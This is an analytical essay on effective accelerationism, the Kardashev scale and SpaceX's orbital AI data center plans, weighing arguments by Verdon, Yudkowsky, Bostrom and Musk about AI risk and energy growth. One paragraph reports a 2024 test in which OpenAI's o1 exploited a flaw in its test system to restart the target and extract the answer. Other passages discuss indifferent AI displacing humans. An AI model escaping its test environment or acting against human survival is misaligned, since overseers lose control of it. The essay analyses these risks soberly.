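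Mowshowitz says that Verdon supports actions he expects would probably kill everyone and is fine with that. He adds that perhaps 15% of people who use the e/acc label agree. Other readers thought this unfair, and one passed on a friend's description of e/acc as "alignment by default", meaning that its supporters expect markets to produce AI that acts as people want. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* also quotes bayeslord calling alignment work valuable "reliability engineering". On this reading, most accelerationists expect humans to survive. But the Kardashev scale measures energy use, not human survival. A structure that captures the Sun's whole output has a K of 2.06 whether it supports trillions of people or only powers machines with no people left.

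### The price of a patch of sunlight

Some accelerationists argue that humans would be safe beside such a structure because the solar system is big and a superintelligence would not need the Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes only this argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the best-known writers on the danger of AI.

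The Earth's disc has an area of πR², where R is the planet's radius, and sunlight at the Earth's distance d spreads over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth therefore intercepts (R/2d)², or about 4.5×10^-10, of the Sun's output. An AI that enclosed the Sun in a shell of collectors would lose that fraction of the Sun's energy by leaving a hole for the Earth. Yudkowsky compares asking for the hole to asking Bernard Arnault, then worth $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't mean he would hand it over. The hole would lower the civilization's K by about 2×10^-11.

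Gains from trade do not guarantee that humans could buy the Earth's sunlight from an AI. Economists since David Ricardo have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make ten hot dogs and 4 to make fifteen buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for each. To have 30 of both, they work 26 and 50 hours alone, but only 25 and 45 if Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. This result depends on both countries continuing to exist, and it does not show that Sylvania's workers produce more than someone else could produce with their land. Horses lost their jobs when cars arrived because their work no longer covered the cost of their hay. Humans would similarly have to use the sunlight to produce more value, by the AI's standards, than the AI could produce with it.

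Yudkowsky also considers an AI that takes a few gigawatts of power and stops there. He thinks companies would replace it, since they want systems that solve hard problems, and training on hard problems rewards persistence. His example of this persistence is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 in which the target computer had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the surrounding test system, started a new copy of the target and had it print the answer.

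Yudkowsky's sunlight argument is valid but narrower than its title suggests. He says it refutes one claim, that the sheer size of space will protect us from AI that doesn't care about us. It does not establish that AI won't care. Earth receives so little of the sun's output that an AI with even a slight fondness for humans would let that sunlight through. At 100 watts per person, keeping eight billion people alive takes 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. So the outcome depends much more on what AI systems value than on the size of the solar system.

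### Will the market keep AI friendly?

Verdon responds that competition will determine what AI systems value. He told Fridman that whoever deploys an AI system is, or should be, liable for what it does, so customers will refuse to buy unreliable ones. He says AI systems survive only while people find them worth running, and compares this with the way people bred wolves into dogs. He also wants many developers and strong open-source models, so that no single AI or government can dominate the rest.

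This mechanism works for ordinary failures. A business that loses money when its AI misbehaves will look for a better one and pay for testing. But the mechanism depends on customers who can notice the fault and a seller who can pay for the damage. It would fail in the case of human extinction, because no company could compensate anyone and no court would exist to hear a claim.

The breeding comparison also assumes that humans will keep choosing which AI systems spread. If AI systems come to run most companies and trade mainly with one another, the ones that spread will be those that suit other AI systems. Fridman put a version of this worry to Verdon, citing the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that natural selection favours AI over humans. Verdon replied that humans plus AI make a powerful combination and that it wasn't clear pure AI would beat it. But it also isn't clear that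 pure AI would lose. Verdon said in the same interview that the world will converge on whatever arrangement grows fastest. If keeping humans alive slows growth even slightly, that would be an arrangement without humans. Having many AIs prevents a monopoly, but it doesn't give indifferent AIs a reason to spare humans, because one that leaves the Earth its sunlight has a little less energy than its rivals.

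### Speed and survival

Someone who wants a Type II future as much as Verdon does still has a reason not to hurry. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* begins with a calculation that seems to support accelerationism. He assumes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10^13 stars. If each star could power computers doing 10^42 operations a second, and a human mind needs 10^17, the supercluster could run 10^38 minds at once. Each second of delay in settling it would then lose about 10^29 potential lives. With only biological humans, at 10^10 per star, each second would still lose more than 10^13.

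But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a small fraction of the future's total value, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years and is equally valuable throughout, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth 10 million years of it. Bostrom uses this reasoning to estimate that such a reduction in existential risk would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

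The same arithmetic applies to climbing the Kardashev scale faster. If energy use grew by 2.5% a year instead of 1%, civilization would reach Sagan's Type I about 380 years sooner. Even if everything afterwards also came 380 years sooner, the gain would not justify an added extinction risk of one in two million.

Bostrom allows an exception for people who care mainly about those already alive, who could all die of old age during a long delay. People with this priority have to weigh those deaths against the danger of catastrophe. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who puts "e/acc" in his online profile, makes a similar argument. According to Torres, he wrote in his manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventable deaths of this kind are a form of murder. This is the best argument for speed, but it concerns medicine in the coming decades and does not support the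 goal of a Type II civilization centuries away. Verdon cannot easily use it, because he told Fridman that he wants to scale up civilization out of responsibility to the future humans it could support, and by Bostrom's calculation safety matters far more than speed for those people.

Verdon can still argue that acceleration is safer, because he regards stagnation and concentrated control of AI as graver dangers than AI itself. If he is right, Bostrom's argument supports acceleration, since Bostrom ranks safety above speed but does not claim that slower is safer. The choice then depends on how likely each danger is, and Verdon's statements about the risk from AI are hard to reconcile. He told Fridman that the future is too chaotic for anyone to estimate the chance that AI kills most humans, but Torres quotes him putting the risk of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero".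 Nobody could know that the risk is close to zero without being able to estimate it, and on Bostrom's figures even a very small risk would outweigh centuries of delay.

### A quarrel within one family

Torres thinks accelerationists and longtermists, the effective altruists who give priority to the far future, are wrong to aim for a vast population spread across the galaxies. Because they share this aim, Torres calls their disagreement about how dangerous AGI is a "family dispute". The longtermist Toby Ord has proposed a fourth Kardashev type for a civilization that uses the energy of the whole universe, about 4×10^46 W. William MacAskill, another longtermist, writes that a civilization twice as large is twice as good if its people are sufficiently well-off. Musk, who has long warned about AI, has called longtermism a close match for his philosophy. Torres considers both camps equally dangerous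 and contrasts them with researchers who study the harms AI does now, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of disinformation.

The two camps do resemble each other, but Torres gives too little attention to the difference MacAskill's condition makes. For a longtermist, energy is worth having if it supports good lives, and a galaxy of unconscious machines would be a disaster however much energy it used. Verdon agrees that such a galaxy would be a disaster, but he measures progress by energy use. Torres also does more to show that the two camps share an aim than to show what is wrong with it. Someone who rejects the aim can still want caution about AI, because extinction would kill everyone alive today.

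A more direct reason to doubt the aim comes from a reader of *On Eating the Sun*, a LessWrong post about dismantling the Sun. The reader expects that under any system that respects human rights even a little, many people, probably the vast majority, would want to keep living on Earth in their physical bodies. This is a strong objection to dismantling the Sun but a weaker one to collecting its light, since a civilization that cared about those people could leave Earth its share of sunlight and still be Type II.

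## Musk's Kardashev plans for SpaceX and xAI

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellite communications in the United States, for permission to launch up to a million solar-powered satellites that would serve as data centers for AI. The company called the system the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the phrase and cites Kardashev's 1964 paper in a footnote.

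SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February. Musk explained the purchase in a memo on SpaceX's website. Universe Today reported that he repeated the Kardashev phrase in it almost word for word. According to Telecompetitor, he expects each ton of satellite to supply 100 kilowatts of computing power, which would add 100 gigawatts a year in the near term and eventually 1 terawatt (TW) a year from Earth. Beyond that, he wants factories on the Moon and a mass driver, an electromagnetic track that launches cargo into space without a rocket. Manufacturing Digital quotes him as saying that these could launch "500 to 1000TW/year of AI satellites into deep space" and harness "a non-trivial percentage of the Sun's power".

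SpaceX also refers to the scale in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The glossary defines "Kardashev Type II", and the company tells investors that a spacefaring civilization will end up "propelling us to Kardashev Type II status".

In a SpaceX video that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed in June, Musk said he used the scale because he wanted the "most objective metric" of a civilization's progress, one that visiting aliens would also use, and he chose harnessed power. Verdon's reason is similar. Musk set a goal of one "microsol", a millionth of the Sun's output. A week later, according to Business Today (2026), he posted that using that much power for AI would give "much more than a million times the intelligence of all of humanity".

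The post is less extravagant than it sounds. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so eight billion brains use about 1.6×10^11 W, and a microsol is more than two billion times as much. AI could therefore use 2,000 times as much power as a brain for the same thinking and still reach Musk's figure of a million. But this holds only if intelligence adds up the way power does, and a million people working on a problem are not a million times as clever as one person.

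### How long would it take?

A microsol is about 3.8×10^20 W, some 20 million times the power humanity uses now, and corresponds to a K of 1.46. The table shows how long it would take to reach that level if the number of satellites launched each year stayed constant and none failed.

| Power added each year | Time to match humanity's 19 TW | Time to one microsol | Time to the Sun's whole output |
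|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GW (near-term figure) | 190 years | 3.8 billion years | 3.8×10^15 years |
| 1 TW (eventual figure from Earth) | 19 years | 380 million years | 380 trillion years |
| 1,000 TW (upper figure from the Moon) | one week | 380,000 years | 380 billion years |

Even the lunar factories, adding a constant 1,000 TW a year, would need 380 billion years to reach Type II, and the Sun will leave its present stable phase in about five billion. They would never get there, because satellites wear out. If each one lasted 20 years, total capacity would level off at 20,000 TW, a K of 1.03.

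The plan therefore depends on production that keeps growing long after the factories reach Musk's figure. If output started at 1,000 TW a year and grew by 10% a year, the total, ignoring wear, would pass one microsol after about 110 years and the Sun's output after about 255. Musk hopes for much faster growth at first. In the video he aimed for 1 GW a year by the end of 2027 and a tenfold increase each year after that, though he told viewers to take the dates "with a grain of salt".

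Compound growth also needs material. SpaceX's *Starmind* page lists its first satellite design, AI1, at 120 kW of average computing power and 70 kW per ton. In the June video, Musk assumed solar panels yielding 250 watts per square metre. Such panels surrounding the Sun at the Earth's distance would produce about 7×10^25 W, and at 70 kW per ton the satellites would weigh about 10^24 kg, nearly 14 times as much as the Moon. One microsol would take less than a ten-thousandth of the Moon's mass, so lunar factories could in principle supply the material for Musk's stated goal. A Type II civilization would need either much lighter satellites or a planet's worth of material.

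The "first step", a million AI1 satellites, is tiny by comparison. It would supply 120 GW, about 0.6% of what humanity uses, and would raise K by 0.0003. In 2025, world energy supply grew by more than 120 GW every five months.

### Why the energy cannot stay on Earth

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. If that energy comes from fuel or nuclear reactions on Earth, the planet has to radiate the heat in addition to what it gets from the Sun, and it can only do so by getting warmer. Balbi and Lingam (2024) use this balance in *Waste Heat and Habitability* to calculate how much warmer it would get.

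Sunlight arrives at 1,360 watts per square metre. Spread over the whole globe that is a quarter as much, and the Earth reflects about 30% of it, so the planet absorbs about 238 watts per square metre. Sagan's Type I, at 10^16 W, would add 10^16 / (5.1×10^14), or 19.6 watts per square metre. The heat a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so from today's average of 288 kelvin the warming is

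ΔT = 288 × [(1 + 19.6/238)^(1/4) − 1] ≈ 5.8 °C.

This leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which traps more heat. Balbi and Lingam regard such figures as underestimates. They treat a rise of about 6 °C as a danger threshold because earlier modelling suggested that rapid warming of that size could cause global biodiversity to collapse. Their second threshold is a rise of about 42 °C, at which a planet may start to lose its oceans to space. By the same formula, the Earth would cross it at about 9×10^16 W, a K of only 1.10. If energy use grows by 1% a year from its pre-industrial level, they expect a planet like ours to become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years.

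Solar power on the ground adds less heat, since the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. Dark panels add heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected, and by Balbi and Lingam's formula, 10^16 W of solar power would warm the Earth by at most about 1.8 °C. But the panels would need almost twice the Earth's land area, assuming average sunlight at the surface of about 180 watts per square metre and panels that convert a fifth of it.

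In the video, Musk argued that the Earth lacks room for enough solar power, since most of the planet is water and much of the rest is too cold or too far north. He concluded that any real share of the Sun's energy has to come from space. He does not make the argument about warming, and the rest of his case is about supply. In the memo, as quoted in SatNow's *SpaceX Officially Announced the Acquisition of Elon Musk's Startup xAI*, he wrote that the Earth cannot meet AI's demand for electricity "without imposing hardship on communities and the environment". SpaceX adds in its prospectus that American electricity generation grew by only 0.1% a year from 2008 to 2023, and that a solar array in space yields more than five times as much energy per unit of area as one on the ground.

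Musk is right to leave warming out of the case for the first satellites. If SpaceX ran all 120 GW on the ground, the waste heat would warm the Earth by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree. Waste heat would force a civilization well above Type I to do most of its work off Earth, but at this stage the reasons for going to orbit are commercial.

### Permission and hardware

The FCC approved the satellites, which SpaceX now calls Starmind, on 25 November 2026, though it granted only part of the application and deferred the rest, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026). SpaceX had asked to be exempt from the usual deployment deadlines, but Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports that it must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. The American Astronomical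 Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed". The Secure World Foundation, which studies the safe use of space, had asked for a review of the effects of so many launches and re-entries. The FCC replied that harm to astronomy and the environment is outside its jurisdiction.

A permit that allows seven years for the first satellite is little evidence that the system will work. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX launched a test satellite with an AI server from the startup Starcloud in November 2025. SpaceX does not expect to start producing AI1 before late 2027. The satellites also depend on Starship, SpaceX's large reusable rocket, which was still making test flights in November 2026. At 100 tons per flight and 70 kW per ton, launching 100 GW a year would take about 14,000 flights, or one every 37 minutes. Those flights would carry 1.4 million tons a year, compared with the roughly 7,400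 tons SpaceX had put into orbit in total by March 2026.

Most of the company's computing is on the ground. It had 1.4 GW of ground-based computing in August, according to Fortune (2026), and Musk named a "tentative target" of 20 GW by the end of 2027, when he hopes to be launching satellites at a rate of 1 GW a year. In *SpaceX's $2 Trillion Gas-Fired IPO* (2026), the energy writer Bryce, who finds Kardashev's idea "obviously true", points out that these ambitions depend on natural gas.

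### Cooling and cost

The most common objection is cooling, because a satellite in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it. SpaceX answers that this is an advantage, since radiators need no chillers or water. It gives a figure of 1,400 watts per square metre of radiator. If that counts both faces, each one emits 700 watts, and the Stefan–Boltzmann law (a perfect radiator emits 5.67×10^-8 × T^4 watts per square metre) gives a temperature of 333 kelvin, or 60 °C. A real radiator would have to be somewhat hotter, partly because the Earth warms it, but chips can run hotter than that. At its peak power of 150 kW, AI1 would need about 107 square metres of radiator and 600 of solar panel, which is large for a satellite but physically possible.

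Launch cost is the harder problem. In its prospectus, SpaceX cites a NASA figure of $2,700 per kilogram for the first Falcon 9, against a historical average of $18,500, and wants Starship to cut that average by at least 99%, to $185 or less. At 70 kW per ton, launching one kilowatt of computing would cost about $39,000 at the Falcon price and $2,600 at the Starship target. The satellite mainly saves electricity. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, running one kilowatt on the ground for five years costs about $3,500, so launch costs less than the power it replaces only below about $245 per kilogram. The solar panels and radiators are an additional cost. Starship would therefore have to come close to its target for the satellites to compete on cost alone, though a company that cannot get a grid connection at any price might pay more.

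Musk sounded more confident about the economics in the memo than SpaceX did in its prospectus four months later. In February he estimated that space would be the cheapest place for AI computation "within 2 to 3 years", as quoted in The Space Review. In the prospectus, SpaceX says only that orbital data centers can "eventually" cost less, and warns that the timeline for 100 GW a year may be "difficult or impossible to determine". Because hardware is hard to repair in orbit, SpaceX plans to test chips on the ground to catch early faults and to shift work to other satellites when one breaks.

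### What Musk wants the energy for

Fortune (2026) reports that Musk, in the memo, described the two companies' mission as building a "sentient sun" that would understand the universe and carry "the light of consciousness" to other stars. He explained the idea further to the magazine Tablet on 1 December. According to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese digest of the interview, he traced it to Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a computer finds that the answer to the universe is 42 but nobody knows the question. Musk concluded that people should expand the scope and scale of consciousness until they can ask the right questions, and that this means going to space.

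Musk wants humans to be part of this future. He told Tablet that he fell out with Google co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "speciesist" for worrying about humanity's fate under AI, and that he founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. He expects machine intelligence to exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, and hopes it will act as humanity's guardian. He also wants copies of human knowledge stored on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space in case civilization on Earth fails.

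Musk sees energy as a means to more consciousness and uses the Kardashev scale to measure progress. Verdon derives the goal of climbing the scale from thermodynamics and does not share Musk's loyalty to biological life. Musk's goal is easier to defend, because he would count a Type II civilization with no humans left as a failure.

But his other remarks weaken the safeguard. Another digest, Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), reports that in October he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that humans are unlikely to keep final control over a superintelligence, which would treat them like chimpanzees in a nature reserve. He would protect them by training AI to seek truth and be curious, so that it finds human civilization too interesting to destroy. But a curious AI might be satisfied with a small sample of humans, or with experiments on them. Chimpanzees in reserves survive because some people care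 about them, and people's curiosity about chimpanzees has not saved their forests outside the reserves.

It is also unclear what "consciousness" includes. In November Musk posted that it is "either an illusion or ubiquitous on a gradient", as The News International's *What if silicon is conscious?* (2026) reported. If it is an illusion, there is nothing to spread. If everything has some of it, a satellite full of chips might count as extending consciousness even if no human benefits. Only Musk's separate commitment to humans would then distinguish his goal from Verdon's.

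### Destiny in a prospectus

SpaceX's critics think it uses the Kardashev language to sell shares. Forrester's *SpaceX's Million‑Satellite Ambition* describes the FCC application, which came just before the merger and a few months before the stock-market listing, as "packaging a narrative" for investors. The company had good reason to want one because, according to the prospectus, its AI business had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, while the profits came from Starlink, its satellite internet service. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) argues that the expected valuation of $1.75 trillion rested far more on future growth than on the existing business.

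Calling the satellites a "first step" towards Type II makes this growth look like part of humanity's progress up the Kardashev scale. But any new source of power, including a gas turbine in Memphis, is a step up the scale, and calling the satellites a first step is no reason to expect later ones. SpaceX also tells investors in the same prospectus that many of its plans involve "unproven technologies or technologies that do not exist".

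The best reply is that SpaceX has done improbable things before. It lands and reuses its rockets, launches more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit and operates about 9,600 satellites. In a June article that traeai (2026) reposted, Andreessen and a co-author called its mission "a serious attempt by one of the most operationally capable founders of our time". A distant aim can also guide engineering long before anyone reaches it. SpaceX developed reusable rockets with Mars in mind and used them to build Starlink, which pays for itself. The company also openly lists its own risks in a legal document.

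This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Musk is insincere or SpaceX incompetent. It makes the first satellites more likely to fly, and perhaps to make money. It makes reaching Type II only slightly more likely, because SpaceX's record covers a few thousand tons in orbit, while Type II requires lunar factories that build billions of tons of satellites a year and then keep growing for centuries. Investors can judge the satellites without the Kardashev scale, by whether customers pay for the computing.
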